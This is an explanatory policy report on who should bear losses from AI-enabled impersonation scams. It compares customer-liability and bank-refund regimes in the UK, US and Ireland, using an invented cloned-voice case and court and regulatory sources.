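# Who should pay when AI-enabled impersonation scams trick people into sending money

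## How an impersonation scam takes the money, and who bears the loss without a special rule

An impersonation scam is a fraud in which a criminal poses as someone the victim trusts, such as a relative, a bank employee, an official or a lover, and talks the victim into sending money. The method is much older than artificial intelligence, but AI makes the imitation easier. A voice clone, which is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person, usually needs only a short recording of them, and a chatbot can keep up written conversations with many victims at once. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026) reports that UK Finance, the trade association of British banks, believes AI has made it easier for criminals to start committing fraud and has helped them mimic people's friends and family.

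The victim of an impersonation scam approves the payment, so the victim has traditionally borne the loss. But several companies handle part of the deception or the transfer, and governments, banks and technology companies now dispute whether any of those companies should pay.

### An invented case in two versions

Ruth Calder, a retired school secretary of 68, has a grown-up daughter, Amy, who posts videos about running. A scammer copies thirty seconds of Amy's speech from one video, opens an account with a commercial voice-cloning website and ticks a box saying he has her permission. At ten past two on a Thursday, he rings Ruth from a mobile number she does not know. During the two-minute call, he types short lines into the website, and Ruth hears Amy's voice say that she has driven into another car, that her phone is broken and she has borrowed this one, and that the other driver will call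 the police unless somebody pays for the damage today.

Ruth then gets a message on a messaging app from an account with Amy's photograph. A chatbot writes this message and about forty more, using Amy's public posts to answer Ruth's questions, and gives her the name, sort code and account number of "the other driver". At five past three, Ruth enters them in her bank's app. The app checks the name against the account and finds a match, because the scammer has supplied the account holder's real name. It then shows a general scam warning and asks what the payment is for. Ruth picks "friends and family" and sends £12,000 by instant transfer.

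The account belongs to a student who has lent it to a stranger for £200. It is a mule account, one that criminals use to receive and pass on stolen money. By twenty past three, £8,000 has gone to a crypto exchange and £4,000 to a bank abroad. The real Amy happens to ring at half past six, and when Ruth reports the scam to her bank ten minutes later, the mule account is empty.

In the second version, the scammer uses a promotional video from Ruth's bank to clone an employee's voice, and makes the bank's number appear on her phone. The caller tells her that thieves are emptying her account and that she must move £12,000 to a "safe account", which belongs to the same student. The caller stays on the line until she has paid. Afterwards the chatbot, under the bank's logo, asks her to leave her account alone until the morning, which delays her report.

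This second script is more common in official descriptions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), the US consumer protection agency, notes that some of the costliest impersonation scams start with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, and end with people moving money to "protect" it. The sum is also realistic. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counted 6,016 British cases in 2025 in which criminals posed as police or bank staff, with losses of £55.5m, or about £9,200 a case. The difference between the scripts matters legally because some laws protect a customer better against someone posing as her bank than against someone posing as her daughter.

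### The companies in the chain

At least nine companies had some part in Ruth's loss, most of them without knowing it. Three of them supplied the AI tools. One trained the voice model (a model developer), another runs the website that sells cloned voices to the public (a deployer), and the third developed the open-weight model that the chatbot runs on. Anyone can download an open-weight model's files and use them without the developer's supervision, and the scammer keeps his copy on his own computer. The bank Ruth pays from is the sending firm, and the bank that holds the student's account is the receiving firm.

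| Company | What it could see | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the voice model | Requests from the voice-cloning website, but not who is behind them | It could refuse to supply websites that do not check consent, or build a detectable mark into the audio |
| Developer of the chatbot's open-weight model | Nothing once the scammer has the files | Only what it could build in before release |
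| Voice-cloning website (deployer) | The scammer's account and means of payment, Amy's recording, every line he types | It could demand proof of Amy's consent, or close the account |
| Phone company | The calling number, the number on Ruth's display, the time and length of the call | It could block a false number, or a line that rings strangers all day |
| Messaging platform | A new account with a copied photograph that writes to strangers; not the words, if the app encrypts them end to end | It could suspend the account |
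| Sending firm | Ruth's payment history, a new payee, an unusual sum, the purpose she picks | It could hold the payment and ring her, or refuse it |
| Receiving firm | The student's identity, a normally small balance, £12,000 in and out within fifteen minutes | It could hold the money or freeze the account |
| Crypto exchange | £8,000 from the student's account, and the wallet that the coins leave for | It could delay the withdrawal |
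| Foreign bank | £4,000 from abroad, and its own customer's identity | It could freeze the money while it is still there |

The company running the voice-cloning website has the clearest evidence of deceit, a recording of Amy next to typed lines about a car crash, but it cannot know who will hear them or whether a payment will follow. Ruth's bank sees the payment but none of the conversation, and because mothers do send their children large sums, a bank that stopped every such transfer would mostly stop legitimate ones. The receiving firm is probably best placed to notice suspicious movement of the money, because few students receive £12,000 and send all of it on within 15 minutes, but it has very little time to act.

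These companies already share some information. UK Finance describes a scheme called Scams Signal, in which mobile networks send signals to banks in real time. Such a signal could help in the bank version, where Ruth is still on the phone to the scammer while she pays. In the daughter version, the call ended almost an hour before she pays, so the network would have nothing unusual to report. Banks also share a platform on which the sending firm can open a case and alert the receiving firm at once. This improves the odds of freezing the money, but only after somebody has noticed the fraud.

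### Why an instant transfer is hard to recall

Ruth made a push payment, meaning she instructed her own bank to send money to another account. In a pull payment, the recipient requests the money, as when a shop charges a card or an energy company collects a direct debit. Pull systems have a process for reversing payments. If a cardholder disputes a charge, her bank can reclaim the money from the shop's bank through the card network, and the shop's bank can recover it from the shop. Bank transfers have no equivalent process, because their designers assumed that a person who sends money has decided to send it.

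In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal deceives the victim into approving a transfer to an account the criminal controls. Most British cases use the Faster Payments System, which moves money between accounts almost immediately. It carried 486,050 of the 519,433 APP scam payments that UK Finance recorded in 2025, and £460.9m of the £576.4m lost.

Once the money has reached the student's account, Ruth's bank cannot cancel the transfer. It can ask the receiving firm to return the money, but that firm can freeze only what is still in the account. Ruth reported the scam more than three hours after the last of the money had left. Each further transfer adds another firm to the search, sometimes under another country's law. Criminals lengthen the trail on purpose. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the UK Payment Systems Regulator,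 describes "second-generation" mule accounts, which receive money from other mule accounts and never from a victim. Crypto makes recovery even harder because the buyer can move the coins from the exchange to a private wallet that no company controls.

Faster payments also leave less time for checks before the money goes. European Business Magazine's *Europe's €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem* reports that since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to settle instant transfers within ten seconds, where they once had hours to look for fraud. A bank can still stop a payment in that time, but software has to make the decision before anyone can check with Ruth's daughter.

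### The default: consent decides who pays

Payment law sorts fraud by whether the account holder consented to the payment. If they did not, for example because a thief used stolen card details, the fraud is unauthorised and the customer has strong protection. Regulation 76 of the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, *Payment service provider's liability for unauthorised payment transactions*, requires the payment firm to refund the money. *Rights and Obligations in Relation to the Provision of Payment Services* (2023), the part of the Regulations that covers refunds, sets the deadline as the end of the business day after the firm learns of the payment. Regulation 77, *Payer or payee's liability for unauthorised payment transactions* (2023), lets the firm make the customer bear up to £35 of the loss if a thief used a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or other payment instrument. A customer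 who acted fraudulently or with gross negligence can lose this protection, but that is unusual. UK Finance expects banks to refund almost all victims of card fraud.

None of this covers Ruth's payment. She entered the details and approved the transfer, and the scammer's lie does not undo her consent. Her bank carried out her instruction, so regulation 76 gives her no refund. She has no contract with the receiving firm or the voice-cloning website. She could sue the scammer, if anyone found him, and perhaps the student, who has £200. Without a special rule, she therefore bears the £12,000 loss in both versions of the case.

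The result would be reversed if the false bank employee had persuaded Ruth to read out a one-time passcode and then made the transfer himself. UK Finance reports that criminals often obtain passcodes this way. Even if the voice, the lie and the sum were identical, the payment would be unauthorised, and the bank would have to refund it unless it could show that Ruth had been fraudulent or grossly negligent. The default depends on who gave the final instruction, regardless of how convincing the deception was.

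European figures give an idea of the default's effect. The European Banking Authority, or EBA (2025), and the European Central Bank found that customers bore about 85% of fraud losses on credit transfers (payments like Ruth's) across the European Economic Area in 2024, mainly because scammers had tricked them into paying. Britain no longer follows the default for most APP scams. Since 7 October 2024, its rules have required payment firms to refund eligible victims.

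### How much money is at stake

UK Finance counted £1.28bn of payment fraud in 2025. Unauthorised fraud accounted for £703.4m, down 5% from the year before, and APP scams for £576.4m, up 19%. There were 3.8 million cases of unauthorised fraud, averaging about £180 each, and 248,070 APP cases, averaging about £2,300. These figures include money that victims later got back. UK Finance records a loss when a firm confirms the fraud, so part of the 2025 total comes from scams that began earlier. This affects investment and romance scams most, because they can run for years before the victim suspects anything.

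A growing share of payment fraud is the kind whose losses fall on the customer by default. APP scams made up 35% of British payment fraud by value in 2020 and 45% in 2025. In the first half of 2026 they made up 48%, or £316m of £659.5m, according to the UK Finance figures in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). In Belgium, fraudulent transfers similarly accounted for €307m of the €369m that banks reported for 2025. The Brussels Times' *Fraudulent bank transactions cost Belgians €369 million in 2025* (2026) cites an official of the country's central bank as saying that scammers have stopped stealing the card and now have the victim do the work.

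Impersonation makes up a smaller share of British APP losses than the publicity around voice clones might suggest. Criminals posing as police or bank staff took £55.5m in 2025, down from £137.3m in 2021, and UK Finance's category for other impersonation adds £36.9m. Together these make up 16% of APP losses, or about 23% if romance scams, in which the criminal poses as a lover, are included. Investment scams were far larger, at £221.5m. It is unclear how many calls like the invented one from "Amy" the £36.9m covers, because UK Finance's description of "other" impersonation lists organisations such as utility companies and government departments but does not mention relatives.

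Americans reported losing $3.5bn to imposter scams in 2025, out of about $16bn lost to all fraud, according to the FTC. The EBA and the European Central Bank put payment fraud, including card fraud, at €4.2bn in 2024 for the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). These figures are a poor basis for ranking the three places, because the American ones come from what victims choose to report and the European ones from returns by payment firms. They also don't separate out AI scams, though the FBI attributed $893m of American losses in 2025 to AI-related scams, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

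There are four competing views on who should bear a loss like Ruth's. The first is that the customer should, unless her bank was at fault. The second is that the payment firms should, and the third is that they should share the cost with online platforms and phone companies. The fourth is that the developers and deployers of the AI should. Supporters of these views disagree about whether liability reduces fraud, how much of the loss AI causes, and how to divide one loss among several firms.

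## The view that customers should bear the loss unless their bank was at fault

Supporters of this view would leave Ruth with her £12,000 loss, because her bank did what she told it to. They make an exception for losses the bank caused, for instance by ignoring her report of the scam. The view's main supporters are banks and their trade associations, and the American ones argue for it most forcefully.

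In June 2026, the American Bankers Association (ABA) and its allies asked a New York court to dismiss a lawsuit over scams on Zelle, a network that American banks use for instant payments between people. According to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA files amicus brief urging N.Y. Supreme Court to dismiss Zelle lawsuit* (2026), they argued that scammers win people over through calls, texts and social media, which banks often can't see. They also warned of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. They added that small banks might leave the network or start charging fees, and that customers might then use less secure ways of paying. Zelle said that New York's attorney general, who brought the lawsuit, wanted to hand criminals "a blueprint for guaranteed payouts with no consequences".

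Other opponents of refunds object that bank customers end up paying for them. *Financial Fraud Crackdown Won't Protect Consumers From Scams* (2024), from the American advocacy group Consumer Choice Center, argues that making banks liable "unfairly places the financial burden of criminal activity" on banks and their customers. Careful customers would pay higher fees or earn less interest to cover the losses of those who fall for scams.

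The objection about cost is weak on its own, because customers in general already pay for card fraud refunds in the same way, and all insurance spreads losses. The objection becomes serious if refunds also increase the total loss, either because customers grow careless or because people who were never scammed file claims. Much of the case for leaving the loss with customers therefore depends on how people behave once they expect a refund, and the rest depends on what a bank owes its customers.

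### The duty to obey: Philipp v Barclays

In 2018, a fraudster told Fiona Philipp and her husband that he was working for the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, alongside the National Crime Agency. The couple went to a Barclays branch twice and asked the bank to send a total of £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates that they believed were safe. On the first visit, her husband falsely told the cashier that he had dealt with the receiving company before. Barclays rang Mrs Philipp before each payment, and both times she confirmed it. The scam needed no AI, but the script was much like that of the fake bank employee who tells Ruth to move her savings.

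Mrs Philipp sued Barclays, arguing that a bank must not carry out a payment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone is defrauding its customer. The High Court rejected her claim without a trial, the Court of Appeal revived it, and in July 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously sided with Barclays. According to the press summary of the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), a bank acts as its customer's agent when it makes a payment. If there is enough money in the account, the bank must pay promptly and need not consider whether the payment is wise. "This duty is strict," wrote Lord Leggatt, as quoted in DLA Piper's *Quincecare Duty Recast by the Supreme Court* (2023). A bank that refused a clear instruction would break its contract, unless the contract allowed it to refuse.

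Mrs Philipp had relied on an older case, Barclays Bank v Quincecare, in which the court recognised a duty to hold back payment. The Supreme Court explained that such cases involve someone who gives instructions on the customer's behalf. For example, a company director might tell the company's bank to send the company's money to his own account. The company never authorised him to steal from it, so if the bank has good grounds for suspicion and pays without asking, it has made a payment its customer did not authorise. Mrs Philipp gave the instructions herself, and nobody disputed that she meant them.

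The judgment supports the banks' policy position less than the result suggests. The court held that regulators, the government and ultimately Parliament should decide whether victims or banks bear these losses, and it noted that Parliament had just provided for mandatory refunds of domestic payments. It also accepted that a bank could promise in its contract to hold back suspicious payments, though Barclays had not done so. It allowed Mrs Philipp to continue with a separate claim that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recall the money. The justices left open whether a bank has a duty to act quickly, and whether a quicker attempt would have had any realistic chance of success.

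Under this reading of the common law, the exception for banks at fault is very narrow. A bank that sends a suspicious payment on its customer's clear instruction has done its duty. If it can be at fault at all, it is mostly for what it does after the customer reports the scam. That would not help Ruth, because the student's account had been empty for more than three hours when she rang. However, Frontier Economics notes that legislation in force since 30 October 2024 gives British banks longer to hold an outgoing payment when they suspect fraud.

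### American law and the Zelle disputes

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the main statute on electronic payments, leads to a similar result. It protects customers against unauthorised transfers, but a customer who is tricked into sending money herself has usually authorised the transfer. Rust (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, written for the Consumer Federation of America, said that scam victims who get relief get it by the voluntary decisions of payment companies "and not by the force of law". Consumer advocates regard this as a gap in the Act. Sanchez-Adams (2025), in *Fraud in Focus*, told a House subcommittee that the law was ambiguous and gave users of person-to-person payment services too little protection. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) recommends shielding people from liability when a fraudster tricks them into starting a transfer.

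Zelle has become the main test of how far banks are responsible. Early Warning Services, owned by seven large banks, launched the network in 2017. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued the company and three of its owners but dropped the case in March 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that President Trump had by then fired the bureau's leader and that his administration had halted nearly all its work. The bureau dismissed the case "with prejudice", so it cannot bring the same claims again, and no court ruled on whether they were true.

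New York's attorney general, Letitia James, filed her own lawsuit in August 2025. She says that Zelle's users lost more than $1bn to fraud between 2019 and 2022, and that the company waited until 2023 to adopt basic safeguards it had proposed four years earlier. In the meantime it advertised Zelle as "backed by the banks, so you know it's secure". Zelle denies the allegations and says that reports of fraud have always been exceptionally rare. According to the ABA's brief, 99.98% of payments have no such report. Losses on the rest can still be large because there are so many payments, so the figure does not settle who should bear them.

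A federal judge sent the case back to state court in February 2026, according to Law360's *The People of The State of New York v. Early Warning Services* (2025). On 20 July 2026, Justice Phaedra Perry-Bond refused to dismiss most of the claims. Consumer Finance Monitor's *New York Court Refuses to Dismiss Attorney General's Sweeping Fraud Case* (2026) explains that she had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true, and did not find that the company had broken the law. Insurance Journal's *Judge Says Zelle Must Face New York AG's Suit Over 'Rampant' Fraud* (2026) reports that, according to the judge, Zelle conceded that it keeps the fees on fraudulent payments. Zelle said it would appeal. The July decision appears to be the latest ruling, so James still has to prove her case.

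James is suing under New York's general laws against fraud and deceptive business practices. She accuses the network's operator itself of misconduct in how it designed, monitored and advertised Zelle. Someone who thinks customers should pay unless the bank was at fault could support her without contradiction. The banks object to counting missing safeguards as fault because they believe it would make them responsible for scam losses in general.

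Congress has considered a more direct change. The U.S. Senate's *Protecting Consumers From Payment Scams Act* (2024) would have treated fraudulently induced transfers like unauthorised ones. The customer's bank and the bank that received the money would have split the cost equally, according to Banking Exchange's *Banking Associations Criticize New Legislation for Financial Scams*. Four banking associations opposed the bill, arguing that it would encourage scams and harm financial inclusion. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. In June 2026, Representative Maxine Waters proposed a similar change for members of the uniformed services only, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*.

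### Do refunds make customers careless?

Britain has required refunds since October 2024, so the prediction about carelessness can be tested there. Frontier Economics looked for signs of carelessness in the rule's first year and found none. Firms can refuse to refund customers who did not take the care required by the consumer standard of caution. They refused about 3% of claims by value, and 4% by number, on this ground. The share of claims from repeat claimants was rising, but it had been rising before the rule and did not rise faster afterwards. Consumer groups told the evaluators that there was "no evidence whatsoever" of widespread moral hazard.

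But the refusal rate is a poor measure of how careful people are, because it also depends on how strictly firms apply the test. Frontier Economics reports that firms found the test hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless. One firm refused more than a quarter of its claims for lack of caution, while others refused none. Nobody tracked these refusals before October 2024, so there is no earlier rate to compare with the 3%. The figures on repeat claims also miss anyone who claims from two different firms.

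Low awareness limits the evidence further. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew of the policy. Among recent victims, 51% had tried to get their money back. Of those who had not, 45% did not realise they could or thought the money could not be recovered. People are unlikely to become less careful because of a guarantee they have never heard of, but their behaviour may change if most customers learn about it.

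In the same survey, 53% of people who had already received a refund were confident that they would get their money back if they sent it to a fraudster again. The figure was 30% among victims who had received nothing and 25% among people who had never been scammed. Being refunded may therefore lead people to expect another refund, but that is different from taking less care, and scam victims may well be warier than before. Getting the money back does not make the experience painless either, since 85% of surveyed victims reported long-term effects.

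Payment firms that worry about moral hazard mostly expect it in small purchases. "You won't bother to check when you're buying a pair of expensive trainers," one told Frontier Economics, though it conceded that it could not prove this. The number of scam payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly in scams involving smaller sums, such as sales of goods that never arrive, which is where these firms would expect carelessness to appear. But scammers also seem to have been asking victims for several small payments instead of one large one, which would raise the count even if customers were as careful as ever.

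Some older British figures count against the idea that refunds make customers much more careless. Before the rule, many banks had signed a voluntary code under which they refunded most victims. In 2023 these banks returned 68% of what their customers lost to APP scams, while firms outside the code returned 17% (excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee). Average losses were almost four times lower on payments that the code covered, whereas much greater carelessness should have made them higher. The code also required its members to detect scams and warn customers, and those controls may account for much of the gap. Still, the comparison is hard to reconcile with refunds causing widespread recklessness.

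None of this tests caution directly. Researchers could do so by telling only some customers about the guarantee and comparing how the two groups respond to the same suspicious request.

### False claims

A separate worry is first-party fraud, in which a customer falsely claims to have been scammed. British firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value, and 0.2% by number, for this reason. These figures exclude false claims that succeeded, which are recorded as genuine scams.

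Firms suspect more false claims than they can prove. Across 18 firms, the quarterly average of suspected false claims rose from 1,500 cases worth £2.4m before the rule to 2,600 cases worth £2.8m after it. The average suspected claim fell from about £1,600 to about £1,100. The whole increase came from medium-sized and large firms that had not joined the voluntary code. Compulsory refunds were a bigger change for these firms, so this roughly fits the banks' argument, but a handful of firms account for the rise and it may not hold for the whole market. One firm put the increase in first-party fraud at 10–20% and said that a first false claim would probably succeed because the firm had so little time to investigate. Consumer groups reply that firms can pause the deadline while they investigate a suspicious claim.

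The sums involved in suspected false claims are small so far. Even if every suspected claim were false, they would total about £11m a year at £2.8m a quarter, compared with the £576.4m of APP losses that UK Finance recorded for 2025. The £11m excludes false claims that nobody suspected and any at firms that did not supply data.

Disputes over purchases may be a bigger burden. For every £100 of confirmed APP losses, firms rejected another £16 of claims because they judged that the customer was in a dispute with a seller rather than the victim of a scam. Many of these customers probably believed their claims, since it is not always clear whether a builder is dishonest or just bad at the job. Here too, there are no figures from before the rule.

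False claims also seem to be growing elsewhere. *False Claims Take a Bigger Share of Fraud Dollars* (2026), from the American payments publication PYMNTS, reports a survey in which false claims made up 4.5% of fraud dollars, about double the share a year earlier. The figure covers fraud in general, so it cannot show how much a refund rule for scams would add to false claims.

### Can ordinary care stop a cloned voice?

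Supporters of refunds answer the argument about carelessness differently. They say the threat of a loss makes people more careful only if they notice they are taking a risk. Ruth heard what she took to be her daughter's voice, and her bank's app confirmed the name on the account. She did not think she was sending £12,000 to a stranger, so she had no reason to consider who would pay if she was wrong. If a convincing voice clone can deceive someone taking ordinary care, leaving the loss with Ruth punishes her without protecting the next victim.

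This argument is strong but slightly overstated. Ruth could not tell the cloned voice from her daughter's, but she had almost an hour before the payment in which she could have rung Amy's usual number and exposed the lie. The scammer had given her a reason not to try by saying that Amy's phone was broken. The argument therefore depends on whether the prospect of bearing the loss would have made her ring anyway.

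The Philipps' case suggests it often would not. They had £700,000 of their own money at stake and no refund rule to protect them, yet Mrs Philipp still confirmed both payments when her bank rang to ask. Frontier Economics heard similar accounts from payment firms. Some customers ignore warnings or refuse to believe they are being scammed. Experienced staff may need several calls, sometimes lasting hours, to persuade them, and some customers are never persuaded.

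Liability might work earlier, by encouraging habits such as agreeing a family password or always ringing back. There is some evidence that habits matter. In a survey of almost 3,000 adults, the Central Bank of Ireland's *New Central Bank research reveals one in three Irish adults have experienced* (2026) found that risky online behaviour was a better predictor of having experienced fraud than age, income or education. But Irish customers already bear most of the cost of payment fraud, and 35% of those surveyed had still experienced fraud or a scam, so the threat of losing money has evidently not been enough to give everyone good habits.

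The case for leaving losses with customers is therefore much stronger for purchase scams, like the trainers, than for impersonation scams, like the cloned daughter. A buyer can look up a seller, compare prices or pay by card, but may not bother if a refund is certain. Legislators worried about moral hazard could make customers bear part of the loss on purchases and still refund victims of impersonation.

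### What Irish victims face

Ireland has no general refund rule for APP scams, and its policy comes close to the view that customers should bear the loss unless their bank was at fault. Irish banks are not automatically liable for scam losses, according to RTÉ, the national broadcaster. Whether a victim gets anything back depends on the kind of scam, how quickly she reported it and her bank's own policy. Kincaid (2023), in *Opening remarks by Director of Consumer Protection Colm Kincaid*, told a parliamentary committee that firms should compensate customers to the extent that a loss came from a failure in the firm's own systems and controls. This idea of fault is wider than the one in Philipp because it can cover what a bank did before the money left. The head of financial crime at the banks' trade body told RTÉ that individuals "must play a key part" in prevention because fraudsters now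 persuade people to pay and no longer need to hack the banks.

On 4 December 2026, the Central Bank of Ireland published a review of how well this works. The Dublin Channel's *Bank watchdog demands tougher action on scams* reports that APP scams caused €74.8m of losses and now make up more than 45% of Irish payment fraud by value, up from 35% in 2024. The regulator examined the main retail banks and a sample of payment firms, which accounted for 43% of the fraudulent payments that Irish firms recorded in 2025. It found that they had invested in detection and other prevention, but told them to do more to investigate every suspected case promptly, trace the money, compensate customers where appropriate, keep clear records and support vulnerable people.

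These shortcomings matter more under a fault rule than under a general right to a refund, because the customer must show that her bank failed. To do that, she needs someone to investigate the payment and keep a record of what the bank's systems detected. The bank holds that information, and it would also have to pay if she proved her case. If it investigates slowly or keeps poor records, she may never find out that she had a claim.

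In Ireland, 38% of fraud victims never report it. Irish payment firms recorded €112.7m of losses from payment fraud of all kinds in 2025, and customers bore €84m of that, or about three-quarters, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026). Customers bore this share even though Irish banks are supposed to pay for their own failures.

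## The view that payment firms should refund victims: the UK rule

Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to refund most APP scam victims whether or not the firms did anything wrong, whereas an Irish victim has to show that her bank failed her. Supporters of the UK rule argue that payment firms can do more than customers to prevent scams and can more easily bear the losses. They can hold this view without thinking that banks are to blame for scams.

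### Why charge payment firms

Whatever tools a scammer uses, he needs the money to pass through a payment firm. Ruth's bank could see a new payee and an unusually large sum while the £12,000 was still in her account. The Payment Systems Regulator, in *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025), accepts that firms cannot yet detect every scam, but notes that they can refuse a payment or block an account when they suspect one. A bank that must refund the scams it misses has a reason to pay for better detection. Ruth also wants to avoid losing £12,000, but she cannot build a system that compares her payment with millions of others. Frontier Economics estimates that scam losses fell after the rule took effect, although they were 22% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, according to UK Finance figures in Business Quarter.

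The other argument is that payment firms can absorb a loss more easily than victims can. £12,000 could be most of a retired school secretary's savings, whereas a large bank can predict roughly how many such claims it will get and budget for them. For most firms that Frontier Economics examined, the annual refund bill either fell after the rule came in or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue. Three firms had larger increases, one of them equal to 2.6% of revenue. Small and growing firms also told the evaluators that fraud controls and claims handling took up a larger share of their income. The argument is therefore more convincing for a high-street bank than for a young payment company.

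Charging the sending firm alone would leave out the bank that held the mule account. The student's bank accepted him as a customer and could see £12,000 enter and leave his account within fifteen minutes. Ruth is not its customer, so without a special rule it loses neither money nor goodwill when she is robbed. Before 2024, receiving firms generally refunded nothing. Relative to all the transfers they received, the firms with the highest rates took in about 25 to 40 times as much scam money as those with the lowest. Some of that gap may come from the kinds of customer they serve, but they were probably not all checking equally well.

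The Payment Systems Regulator's *Policy clarifications* explain that the rule covers only the victim's payment to the first mule account. The student's bank must therefore contribute to Ruth's refund, but the crypto exchange and the foreign bank owe nothing. A British bank that held the next mule account would also owe nothing, even if it had ignored obvious signs of laundering. This limit makes claims much simpler to settle, but it gives firms further down the trail less incentive to stop laundering.

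### From a voluntary code to a legal duty

The campaign for refunds began well before cloned voices became a concern. According to Ramsey, in *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, the consumer group Which? made a formal "super-complaint" to the regulator in 2016, demanding that banks protect customers who had been tricked into paying. A voluntary code followed in 2019. Most major banks signed it and promised to refund blameless victims, and by 2022 it covered about 90% of relevant transactions. TSB did not sign but offered its own refund guarantee, and returned about 80% of losses, more than all but one of its competitors.

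Firms that had neither joined the code nor guaranteed refunds themselves returned only 17% of losses in 2023, compared with 68% for code members. Including TSB, which was outside the code but had its own guarantee, raises the 17% to 48%, so one bank's guarantee accounted for much of the money refunded outside the code. Two victims of the same scammer could be treated very differently depending on where they banked. The government had already committed to compulsory refunds in 2021, and in 2023 Parliament ordered the Payment Systems Regulator to introduce them.

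The Payment Systems Regulator's *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024) describes how the regulator twice changed its position on the maximum refund. In September 2022 it proposed no upper limit, as under the voluntary code. In December 2023 it set a limit of £415,000 a claim, having judged the risk to firms' finances to be low. Parts of the industry kept objecting that large claims could bankrupt small firms and deter investors. On 4 September 2024, about a month before the rule was due to start, the regulator proposed lowering the limit to £85,000. It allowed two weeks for responses and confirmed the lower figure on 25 September.

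Of the 147 people and organisations that responded, 120 wanted to keep the £415,000 cap. Most of those 120 were individual consumers, while the organisations split evenly, with twenty on each side. The regulator reasoned that an £85,000 cap would still cover 99.8% of cases in full and about 90% of the money lost. People might also recognise the figure, because it matched the deposit protection limit at the time. Frontier Economics later found that more than 95% of the eligible money fell under the cap. The concession the industry won therefore makes little difference to the total bill, but it matters a great deal to the few victims who lose more than £85,000.

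### What the rule requires

The duty applies to about 900 payment firms, according to the *APPR RCMS Product Outline* (2025) from Pay.UK, the company that runs the Faster Payments System. A parallel rule with the same cap covers CHAPS, a system for large or urgent transfers such as house purchases. Protection covers only individuals, businesses with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2m, and charities with an annual income below £1m.

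Pay.UK's *FPS Reimbursement Rules* (2026) set out what happens after a victim reports a scam. Ruth rings her bank at 6:40 on Thursday evening. Her bank has two business hours to notify the student's bank, and business hours run from nine to five, so the deadline is 11 on Friday morning. By then the money has been gone for almost twenty hours. The student's bank has until the end of Tuesday to send any relevant information, and Ruth's bank must wait until then to finish its assessment unless the student's bank answers sooner. Ruth should have her refund by the end of the following Thursday, the fifth business day.

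Ruth's bank can pause this deadline while it waits for information, for instance about whether she is vulnerable or whether her claim is honest, but it must decide within 35 business days. Once it has paid her, it can ask the student's bank for half, and that bank has five business days to pay. Ruth's bank alone decides whether her claim qualifies, although the student's bank bears half the cost. The split stays 50/50 even if either bank ignored an obvious warning sign.

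A sending firm may deduct an excess of up to £100 per claim. The regulator introduced the excess to discourage carelessness, though £100 is unlikely to make someone about to send £12,000 more careful. The victim must also claim within 13 months of the last payment. This deadline matters little in a case like Ruth's, which comes to light within hours, but far more in investment scams. Frontier Economics cites figures from Refundee, a company that represents victims, which suggest that victims of investment scams may take as long as a year and a half, on average, to come forward.

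The firm can refuse a refund if the customer was party to the fraud or claimed dishonestly, or if she failed the consumer standard of caution. The standard has four parts:

- She should take account of a specific warning from her bank or an authority such as the police.
- She should report the scam promptly once she knows or suspects it.
- She should answer reasonable requests for information.
- She should agree to her bank reporting the scam to the police, or report it herself.

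To refuse a refund because the victim fell short of one of these, the bank must prove that she did so through gross negligence, which the regulator describes as a "significant degree of carelessness".

Ruth's bank would struggle to meet this test. The app showed her a general scam warning, but the standard refers to one that clearly assesses how likely the particular payment is to be a scam. She reported the loss ten minutes after learning the truth. In the version with the false bank employee, the chatbot persuades her to leave her account alone until morning, but her duty to report begins only when she suspects something. She could have rung Amy before paying, but none of the four parts requires customers to check a story themselves. The bank would have a better case if someone had called to tell her that the payment was very probably a scam, and she had insisted on making it anyway.

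The caution test and the excess do not apply to a customer whose vulnerability affected her ability to protect herself from the scam. The Payment Systems Regulator uses the Financial Conduct Authority's definition of a vulnerable person as someone who is especially susceptible to harm because of her circumstances, which can be temporary. Being 68 would probably not qualify Ruth on its own, but a recent bereavement might. In a 2024 information sheet, the regulator also exempted people from the excess if paying it would cause them financial stress.

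Firms had until April 2025 to add a right to a refund to their customer contracts. This partly addresses the judgment in Philipp, which depended on what Barclays had promised in its contract. A bank must still carry out its customer's instruction, but a customer who was scammed into giving it can now sue for a refund under the contract.

### What the rule leaves out

Ruth's payment qualifies because she sent it by Faster Payments from one UK account to another that she did not control. If the scammer had given her the details of an account abroad, she would have had no claim, because the rule excludes international payments. Mrs Philipp's £700,000 went to the United Arab Emirates, so the rule would not cover it even today.

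Payments to crypto exchanges are also excluded. In a typical case, the victim transfers pounds to an exchange account in her own name, buys coins and sends them to the scammer over a system that the rule does not cover. Losses from both crypto and international scams have grown since 2023. This exclusion does not affect Ruth, even though £8,000 of her money ended up at a crypto exchange, because the student's account sent it there.

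The rule excludes transfers between a person's own accounts, but an account in the victim's name counts as hers only if she controls it, meaning that she can get into it and make payments from it. In a "safe account" scam, if the scammer opens an account in Ruth's name and keeps the login details to himself, her payment into it can still qualify. If she opens the account herself and then sends the money on to him, the rule can cover the second transfer but not the first, and she would claim from the firm that made the second transfer.

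The rule doesn't cover card payments, payments for an unlawful purpose, accounts at credit unions or genuine disputes with a seller. It also seems to exclude a transfer between two customers of the same bank if the bank settles it in its own books, because the rule covers only money that moves through the payment system. If the student had used the same bank as Ruth, Ruth might have had to rely on the bank's goodwill or a complaint to get a refund.

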